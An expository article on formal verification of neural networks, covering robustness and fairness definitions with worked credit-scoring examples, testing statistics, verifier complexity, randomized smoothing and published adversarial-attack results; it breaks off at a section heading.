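# Why neural networks need formal verification: robustness and fairness in driving, face recognition and credit

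## The argument for verification and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by running the function on examples and correcting its errors, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Formal verification means proving, usually by computer, that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long used it on hardware and security protocols, and since 2010 researchers have adapted it to neural networks. Much of their work concerns robustness and fairness. A network is robust if slight changes to an input do not change its answer. It is fair, in one common sense, if a person's sex, race or age does not change its answer.

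Pham, Li and Sun (2020) write in *SOCRATES*, a paper on a software platform for analysing neural networks, that these networks have bugs, as ordinary programs do. Some are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly, usually on purpose, so that the network answers wrongly. Others are discriminatory instances, people who would get a different answer if their sex, race or age were different. Because companies use neural networks in self-driving cars, face recognition and personal credit rating, the paper argues that researchers should develop systematic ways of analysing them.

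They use "analysing" to mean testing as well as proving, and one of the two new methods in their platform is a form of testing. A reader could therefore accept everything they write and still conclude that better tests are enough. Other researchers supply the rest of the argument for proof, and the full case rests on four premises.

- Networks have faults that accuracy scores hide. An accuracy score is the share of a fixed set of test inputs that the network gets right, and it gives no direct information about any other input.
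- The faults matter where people use the networks. A misread digit in a laboratory harms nobody, while a misread speed limit might.
- Testing cannot rule the faults out. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, give an example from automated steering: on a route with 133 camera positions, ten strengths of fog at each position already make 10¹³³ combinations, and real fog does not come in ten strengths.
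- Proofs can be had for the properties that matter. This requires both that computers can find proofs for networks of a useful size and that the provable properties are ones that road users and borrowers need.

A critic can accept three of these and still reject the argument by denying the one that remains.

### From numbers to a decision

A computer stores a photograph of a road sign as a list of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. It stores a loan application the same way, with income, debts and age as numbers and sex as a code. A neural network turns this list, x, into a score for each possible answer, and the label L(x) is the answer with the highest score. The network computes these scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common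 function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that a reader can work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = 1 − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

The answer is positive when y is zero or more. Suppose a lender used this network to approve loans, where x₁, which runs from 0 to 8, is a code for the applicant's age band and x₂ is a measure of their finances. Age is a protected attribute, which means the decision may not lawfully or fairly depend on it. An applicant with the values (4, 0) gets y = 0.2 and therefore receives the loan.

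### Robustness and fairness

A network is locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, L(x′) = L(x).

The expression between the bars is the largest change to any single input value, and ε, the perturbation bound, limits that change. For a photograph of a stop sign, local robustness means that the answer stays "stop" as long as no pixel gets brighter or darker by more than ε.

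The lender's network is locally robust at (4, 0) for ε = 0.5. Within that distance, x₁ is at least 3.5 and 6x₂ lies between −3 and 3, so both ReLU inputs are positive and the formula simplifies to y = 1 − 0.2x₁. Since x₁ is at most 4.5, y is at least 0.1, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in this region. For ε = 1 the property fails, because the input (5, 1) gives y = −0.1. Whether the network is robust here therefore depends on ε, which someone has to choose on non-mathematical grounds.

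Proving local robustness at one photograph of a stop sign does not prove it at another. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which they have proved local robustness. If a network reads 95 of 100 signs correctly and the proof succeeds for 60 of those, its certified accuracy is 60 per cent. Global robustness places the same condition on all pairs of nearby inputs and is much harder to prove.

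Individual fairness, in most verification work, is the following condition:

for every x and x′ that differ only in a protected attribute, L(x) = L(x′).

A man and a woman who apply for a loan with the same income, debts and history must get the same decision. If they do not, their applications form a discriminatory pair. The lender's network approves the applicant at (4, 0) and refuses the applicant at (8, 0), for whom y = −0.6. These two form a discriminatory pair because they differ only in age band. Ma and colleagues also describe a looser notion of similarity, in which the other attributes may differ by small, fixed amounts. This makes the condition stricter because it covers more pairs.

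Group fairness compares rates across groups. A lender satisfies one version of it, statistical parity, by approving the same share of women as of men. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) showed in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a lender can do this and still treat individuals unfairly, for instance by approving the men most likely to repay and an equal share of women whom it picked badly. Conversely, a network that treats each matched pair alike will still approve men and women at different rates if their incomes differ enough. Computing an approval rate also requires knowing who applies.

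### One logical form for both properties

Local robustness and individual fairness have nearly the same logical form. Pham and colleagues write every property as "for all inputs, precondition implies postcondition". For robustness, the precondition is that two inputs lie within ε of each other, and for fairness it is that they differ only in the protected attribute. Both properties have the same postcondition, L(x) = L(x′), which requires the same answer for both inputs. A program that can search for violations of one property can therefore search for violations of the other.

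Their own program does this by turning the search into a minimisation. It computes a number that is zero when a candidate input satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition, and positive otherwise, then adjusts the candidate step by step to reduce it. Their first example is a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The starting image shows a 7, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. In about one second, the program found an image within ε of the original that the network labels differently.

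The second example is a network that predicts from 13 census attributes whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Pham and colleagues fixed one person's record and let only age, race and gender vary. In less than a second, the program found that changing the age entry from 4 to 2.8769 flips the prediction. An adult's age entry of 4 must be a code for an age band, and if the codes are whole numbers, nobody has the code 2.8769. The program only kept each value within its permitted range. The network therefore violates the property as written, but this does not yet show that two possible people would get different predictions.

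Across 2,494 such tasks, their results table lists 1,002 counterexamples (the running text gives 992). For robustness and fairness they used only inputs that the networks had classified correctly, so an accuracy score on the same inputs would have missed these faults. At ε = 0.1, the program found counterexamples for 91 of 95 images on one digit classifier but for only 1 of 95 on another. On a credit model it found them for 44 of 100 people in a total of three seconds, though the doubt about fractional codes may apply there too.

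In these examples one input stays fixed. When both inputs can vary, the checker has to analyze two runs of the same network together. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. They use this construction for both global robustness and global fairness. The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses a standard language for stating properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only version 2.0 of that language, new in 2026, can express properties that involve several runs of one network. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, already check robustness and individual fairness with the same engine, and they list group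 fairness as future work.

### Proofs, counterexamples and samples

Every check begins with a specification, which states exactly what property the model should have and for which inputs. Verification proves that the property holds for all of those inputs. Falsification finds a counterexample, an input or pair of inputs that breaks it. For a loan model, verification would prove that no applicant in the specified range gets a different decision because of sex. Falsification would produce two applications that differ only in sex but get different decisions, which anyone can confirm by running them through the model.

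A verifier is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, and often it finds neither. In the competition, a verdict may be "proved", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. For example, if a sound verifier reports that a network classifies a stop sign correctly under every permitted change, then the network does. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property.

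The lender's network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Around (4, 0) with ε = 0.5, neither hidden neuron can exceed 7.5, so y cannot fall below 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.5. That bound is correct but too loose to show that y stays positive, which the earlier calculation proved. It is loose because the method ignores that no single input brings both neurons to 7.5. A verifier that relied on this method alone would have to return "unknown". A false proof does more harm than an "unknown", and the competition's scoring reflects this: a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

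A statistical guarantee is a bound, estimated from random samples, that holds with a stated probability. A lender might draw applications at random, switch the sex on each, and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the decision stays the same for at least 95 per cent of applicants. Pham and colleagues built a method of this kind and tried it on a network that gives steering advice to aircraft. After 300 samples it accepted the hypothesis that the property being tested held with a probability of at least 0.955. Their falsification program then found a counterexample in less than a second.

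The two results do not conflict. Under the reported settings, the test would have ended after 280 samples in a row that satisfied the property, so a run that ends at 300 must contain 299 that satisfied it and one that violated it. The statistical method counts that violation as one sample among 300, whereas in verification a single violation shows that the property does not hold. Which answer is more useful depends on where the inputs come from. Ordinary loan applicants may resemble a random sample, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign chooses the input.

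### Where the two lines of work began

Early work on verifying networks came from engineering. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. They trained it on 141 examples, all with hand positions within the safe range of ±0.35 metres. Its estimated error was 0.024 metres, which they considered very satisfactory. Their program nevertheless found joint angles for which the prediction fell outside ±0.55 metres, and it proved that the prediction stays within ±0.575 metres for all permitted angles.

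This small case supports the premise that good average scores can hide faults. It only partly supports the premise that proofs can be obtained, since the proved range was about 64 per cent wider than the desired one. Seven years later, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each.

Individual fairness began elsewhere, in a discussion of advertising and credit. Dwork and colleagues started from a newspaper report that a credit card company used tracking data to decide which cards to show visitors to its website. They proposed that similar people should be treated similarly, and gave the idea a precise form:

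D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives person x's probability of each outcome, D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If d is zero for two applicants who differ only in sex, their probabilities must be identical. Verifiers check this special case, with a definite decision in place of probabilities. This avoids having to measure how similar any two people are. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply that measure, and they called justifying it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

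### Three objections

One objection to formal verification is that testing and monitoring are enough. Developers of automated vehicles already test and patch their systems and assemble the evidence into a safety case. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) recommends formal certification, which requires a lot of computation, only for safety-critical or security-critical uses.

Another criticism is that researchers prove the wrong properties. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that hardly anyone could write "slow down at a stop sign" as a constraint on pixels. Ghalan and colleagues add that a value of ε large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera can form.

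Fairness depends on more than the network. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, so a lender can pass the matched-pair check and still turn away most applicants from a minority neighbourhood.

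## What mathematics shows about testing and proof

Elementary probability shows exactly how much a clean test record proves. Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of the inputs it will meet in use. If a tester draws N of those inputs at random, the chance that the system fails on none of them is (1 − p)^N. If the tester finds no failures, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every p for which this chance is below 0.05. The largest remaining p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

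Ten thousand trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a lender that decides a million applications a year would make 300 faulty decisions. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that the system stays the same, so a lender that retrains its model has to start counting trials again.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to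 about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though robotaxi fleets have driven far more since.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo that require billions of miles, because they rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The paper proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Its objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact binomial formula.

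Injuries are common enough to test for. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough. The RAND calculation is therefore an argument only against relying on test-driving before the cars go on sale as evidence about deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. Formal proof would not necessarily fill this gap, because a proof that a network reads a stop sign correctly under small pixel changes does not give a death rate either.

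### Why random tests miss what an attacker finds

A low failure rate on random inputs gives little protection against an attacker. A linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs with no hidden layers, is enough to show why. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel value can change by at most ε = 0.1.

The worst change moves every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each pixel contributes 0.01, and the total is 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel, most contributions cancel, and the typical total is √784 × 0.01 = 0.28. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, limits the chance that the coin tosses get even halfway to the worst case:

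exp(−3.92² / (2 × 784 × 0.01²)) = e^−98

That is about 3 in 10⁴³, so no feasible number of random tests would find such a change. An attacker who knows the weights can find the worst change immediately from their signs.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this mechanism as the main cause of adversarial examples. If each of n inputs can change by at most ε and the weights have average size m, the worst change moves the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same. They tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent.

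For networks with hidden layers, they replaced the weights with the slope of the training error at each pixel. One digit network then misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Training it on images with random noise made little difference, with error rates of 86.2 per cent for one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent for another. Training it on images altered in the worst direction cut the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

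In the 784-pixel example, the worst change is 28 times as effective as a typical random one, and 28 is the square root of 784. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this relationship holds generally for linear classifiers. To alter the answer of a classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long, in straight-line distance, as the shortest change that works. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface that separates one answer from another, is nearly flat. Their formulas fitted deep image classifiers well. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for two common models of noise.

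This is good news for an engineer who worries only about sensor noise, as Fawzi and colleagues point out, because a classifier can withstand random noise even on images close to its boundary. They also considered someone who can change an image only along a few randomly chosen directions. With one per cent of the directions, that person needs a change about ten times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary. In a complex image, the longer change may still go unnoticed.

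The linear explanation is in dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that traces exactly how a network's output changes along a line between two inputs. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in one region where the network is linear. They did not, and lines in the adversarial direction crossed more of these regions than lines in random directions. This undermines the explanation of why networks have adversarial examples, but it weakens the argument about testing less, because that argument needs only a fairly flat decision boundary, which the measurements by Fawzi and colleagues support directly.

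Changing an input can change the correct answer as well as the classifier's, so a changed answer is not always a mistake. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) analyses the case where the classifier and the correct rule are both linear. If their weights point in roughly the same direction, an adversarial example exists only where the input is further from the correct boundary than from the classifier's. Otherwise, a change large enough to alter the classifier's answer also alters the correct one.

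### One small network, worked in full

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to test, attack and verify by hand. Its inputs are an applicant's declared income x₁ and documented income x₂, both in units of $100,000:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

score = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

The lender approves the loan if the score is positive. At least one of the two neurons is always zero, and the other equals the gap between the two incomes, so the network approves anyone whose incomes differ by less than $30,000. This is a poor lending rule because it ignores how much the applicant earns, but it keeps the arithmetic short. An applicant at (0.60, 0.50) scores 0.2 and gets the loan.

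That decision is locally robust for ε = 0.08 if it stands whenever each figure is off by at most $8,000. With errors of that size, the declared income lies between 0.52 and 0.68 and the documented income between 0.42 and 0.58. Their difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so h₁ is at most 0.26 and h₂ is at most 0.06. Subtracting both from 0.3 gives a lower bound of −0.02, which is too loose to determine whether the decision is robust.

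Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is larger, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.3 − 0.26 = 0.04. If x₂ is larger, h₁ is zero and the score is at least 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24. The score is positive in both cases, which proves the property. The property fails for ε = 0.11, because the allowed input (0.71, 0.39) scores −0.02.

| ε | Minimum from interval bounds | Minimum after splitting | Result |
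|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Proved without a split |
| 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.04 | Proved after a split |
| 0.11 | −0.14 | −0.02 | Counterexample at (0.71, 0.39) |

Random testing would eventually have found the fault at ε = 0.11. The network refuses the loan in about 0.4 per cent of the permitted square, so a hundred random tests miss the fault about two times in three, and a thousand rarely miss it. Sampling is a reasonable way to search with two inputs, but it was hopeless with 784.

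At ε = 0.10 the outcome depends on how the computer rounds. At the worst point, (0.70, 0.40), the exact score is 0 and the lender refuses the loan. In double-precision arithmetic, however, 0.7 − 0.4 comes out slightly below 0.3, so the score is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is positive, and the lender approves. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that current verifiers prove statements about the exact network, not the rounded one that users run.

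Such cases also arise in the annual verifier competition. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the stated input range. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

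A local check can miss unfairness. Suppose the lender uses the same network but subtracts 0.05 from the score of everyone in one group. The applicant at (0.60, 0.50) scores 0.20 or 0.15, depending on group, and gets the loan either way. A verifier could prove that everyone within 0.07 of that point does too. But an applicant at (0.60, 0.33) scores 0.03 in one group and −0.02 in the other, so group alone decides who gets the loan. The same is true whenever the two incomes differ by at least $25,000 but less than $30,000.

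A lender can check an existing applicant without a verifier by running the network once for each group and comparing the results. Checking people who have not yet applied is harder. If one applicant in 10,000 falls into the band, the lender needs about 30,000 random applications for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A verifier can instead take two copies of the network, one for each group, and search for incomes that score above zero in one copy but not in the other. When x₁ is the larger figure, the two conditions reduce to 0.25 ≤ x₁ − x₂ < 0.30, and any incomes that satisfy this are a counterexample.

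### Larger networks

Interval bounds work the same way in a network of any depth. The verifier starts with the range of each input, computes the range of each neuron in the first layer, and uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the next layer. This is fast, but the ranges get looser from layer to layer.

Most current verifiers therefore bound a neuron with sloping lines, which preserve some of the dependence between neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes the usual method. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the credit network at ε = 0.08, with z = x₁ − x₂, the two upper lines add up to 0.625z + 0.0975. Since z is at most 0.26, the sum is at most 0.26 and the score is at least 0.04. This proves the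 property without a split, because the lines preserve the fact that one neuron falls as the other rises.

However, using lines to bound each neuron separately limits how tight the results can be, whatever slopes are chosen. Bounding several neurons jointly gives tighter results but takes more computation. Shmuel and Katz did this only for a few selected neurons. On robustness questions about handwritten digits, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49 per cent more cases than the original and ran 17 per cent faster.

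When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into cases, as in the credit example, using a method called branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose input could have either sign, treats the two signs as separate problems with tighter bounds, and splits again if necessary. It stops when every remaining case has a positive bound or it finds a counterexample. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with sloping-line bounds computed on graphics processors.

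Once a ReLU network has no undecided neuron left, it is a linear function, which a computer can check exactly. A verifier that keeps splitting is therefore complete in principle. The number of cases can double with every neuron, so 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but most of these never arise. In the credit network at ε = 0.05, the difference x₁ − x₂ cannot be negative, so neither neuron needs a split. Katz and colleagues similarly found that their program could ignore many neurons in their aircraft networks, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

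### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also tried to show that the doubling is not peculiar to their method. They argued that deciding such properties is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, and a computer can check it by running the network once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

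The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or", and the task is to make all the clauses true at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then a few simple neurons can do the logic:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise.
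- "All n clauses are true" becomes the requirement that the clause values add up to n.

For example, a puzzle might consist of two clauses, "a or b or not c" and "not a or not b or c". With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, both clauses equal 1 and the network's output is 2. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause equals 0 and the output is 1. The output can reach 2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, meaning values of a, b and c that make both clauses true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output for a puzzle with n clauses can reach n would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

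One step needs care, because a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If a, b and c are all 0.5, every clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, even in a puzzle with no solution. Katz and colleagues add neurons that are meant to keep each input x close to 0 or 1. For a small number t, they require

ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) ≤ t

At x = 0.5 the left side is zero, so 0.5 satisfies this condition. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 instead fixes the problem. The expression equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

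A later paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), proves that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one layer and for simple specifications. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that this holds even when all the neurons are ReLUs. It also supplies a bound that was missing from the earlier argument that the problem belongs to NP.

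The theorem concerns the hardest cases. It rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. Lenders do not train networks to encode logic puzzles, and the theorem cannot be used to predict how long the proof for a particular credit model will take. It also suggests that, although a counterexample is quick to check, proving that none exists may require covering an enormous number of cases.

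### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Global robustness, taken literally, requires a classifier to give the same answer for any two inputs within a distance ε of each other. This is impossible for any classifier with continuous inputs that gives more than one answer. A straight line between two inputs with different answers can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The answer must change across at least one of these steps, so the inputs at its two ends are within ε of each other but get different answers.

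The credit network approves an applicant at (0.60, 0.50). As the documented income is lowered in steps of $1,000, the score falls to 0.01 at (0.60, 0.31) and 0 at (0.60, 0.30). A difference of $1,000 therefore decides the loan, as small differences do for some applicants at any lender with a cut-off.

Strict individual fairness does not have this problem. If two applicants differ only in sex, no series of small steps leads from one to the other, and a network can treat every such pair alike while still refusing some loans. The problem returns in the looser version, which also allows small differences in the applicants' other attributes.

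Athavale and colleagues repair the definition by exempting inputs on which the network is unsure. Classifiers commonly convert their scores into numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence conf(x) is the largest of these. The repaired condition is:

for every x and x′ within ε of each other, if conf(x) > κ, then L(x) = L(x′).

Someone has to choose the threshold κ. For a network with one score s, where a positive score means yes, the usual formula for confidence is 1/(1 + e^−|s|), which is 0.5 at the boundary. In the credit network, changing each income by at most 0.05 changes the score by at most 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a confidence of about 0.525. The network therefore satisfies the repaired condition at every input for ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.525.

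Another repair lets the classifier decline to answer near the boundary. In the version that *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes, two nearby inputs must get the same answer unless the classifier abstains on at least one. In the credit network, abstaining whenever the score lies between −0.05 and 0.05 would be enough. The lender would then need another way to decide those applications, such as sending them to a loan officer.

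Athavale and colleagues tested their condition on a small network trained on 1,000 German credit records, with κ between 0.5 and 0.9 and ε between 0.001 and 1. They found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7 and obtained proofs above 0.75, even when ε was large. The usefulness of such a proof depends on how many applicants exceed the threshold. If ε spans the full range of every input variable, all inputs count as neighbours. A network that gives both answers can then pass only if no input exceeds the threshold, so the proof protects no applicants.

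A proof may require a very high confidence threshold. The researchers checked whether ethnicity could change a prediction by a network trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They found counterexamples at a threshold of 0.99, but at 0.999 they proved there were none, after almost three hours of computation. High confidence also doesn't show that an answer is right. The digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

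### Guarantees from random samples

Besides estimating a failure rate, sampling can be used to build a classifier with a provable margin around each input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that takes any classifier f and runs it on many copies of the input, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input value. The new, smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often on the noisy copies.

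Let pA be the probability of the most common answer under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that g gives the same answer for every change shorter than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Length again means straight-line distance. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

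Suppose a classifier gives the top answer with probability pA, and the input then changes by δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls the most for a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. With only two possible answers, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of the change. This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), which is the same radius as before. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the internal structure of f. The method therefore works on networks too large for the verifiers of the time.

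Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for pA, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false guarantee. If all n copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), by the same rule as for test drives without failures, so the upper limit on the combined probability of all other answers is about 6.9/n. With 100,000 copies, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere.

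On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49 per cent for changes shorter than 0.5. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Adding more noise allows certification against larger changes, but it also makes the photographs harder to classify, which lowers certified accuracy for small changes.

The guarantee applies only to g, so a company that certifies g but installs f has no guarantee. It also covers only changes whose total length is within the radius, and small changes spread over a whole image can exceed that. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each of them by one brightness level out of 255 produces a length of 1.52, more than twice the example's radius of 0.64. That radius does allow a single value to change by almost two thirds of its range. Rotating the picture or moving the camera usually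 produces a change far longer than 1.52.

In use, g also has to sample, and it abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and so make g abstain much of the time. A car would then have to act without a classification of the road sign.

Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate gives a distance within which the answer stays the same, whether that answer is right or wrong. If an attacker has already altered the image, the method may certify the wrong answer. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives one particular answer with probability 0.75. If there is only one other answer and σ = 0.5, the formula certifies every image at a radius of 0.34.

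## Attack experiments in the laboratory and on the road

Researchers first found by experiment that small, deliberate changes to an input can make neural networks give wrong answers, and looked for an explanation afterwards. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing. One of their networks, which read handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. It made no errors on its training images and misread 1.64 per cent of the test images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with an average size of about 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made it misread every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5 per cent of the images.

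Szegedy and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs. Across 64 photographs, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two brightness levels out of 255. They report finding a barely visible change of this kind for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

An image altered to fool one network sometimes fools others too. The images that fooled a digit-recognition network with 200 neurons per layer also fooled one with 100 neurons per layer 20.3 per cent of the time, although larger random noise caused no errors in the smaller network. For some other pairs of networks the figure was about 2 per cent. An attacker who cannot see inside a commercial product can therefore design altered images using a similar network, and these may also fool the product.

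This search took many steps for each image, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the slope only once. With ε = 0.25, their method made a digit classifier without hidden layers misread 99.9 per cent of the test images. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 0.1 on a rescaled range of pixel values, the network misread 87.15 per cent of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

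Training on altered images helped against this one-step attack and has since become the most widely studied defence. Cullen and colleagues recount that other researchers responded with multi-step attacks, which led to new defences and then to attacks on those defences.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

The public leaderboard RobustBench compares defended networks under the same rules. On its CIFAR-10 list, an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 3 per cent. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, searches within that limit for a change that makes the network misclassify the image. The network's accuracy under attack is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after all four attacks. If another attack has lowered the accuracy further, the leaderboard also gives that lower figure.

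An ordinary network on this list classifies 94.78 per cent of the unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best defended network, from 2024, classifies 93.68 per cent of the unaltered images and 73.71 per cent of the attacked ones correctly. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. The attacks still make it misclassify about one in five of the images that it otherwise gets right.

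In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the leaderboard's results for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a limit of 4 brightness levels. The table adds the best network for RobustBench's CIFAR-100 task, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

| Networks | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 defended networks | 87.49 | 53.44 |
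| CIFAR-10, best defended network | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, best defended network | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, average of 30 defended networks | 73.12 | 46.69 |

The difference of about one percentage point between the first and third rows understates how much ordinary accuracy defended networks lose, because the ordinary network on the leaderboard is not a strong one. Bunzel notes that the best ordinary network for CIFAR-10 classifies 99.50 per cent of the images correctly, so the best defended network makes more than twelve times as many errors on unaltered images. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, defended networks lose an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

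### Defences that later attacks broke

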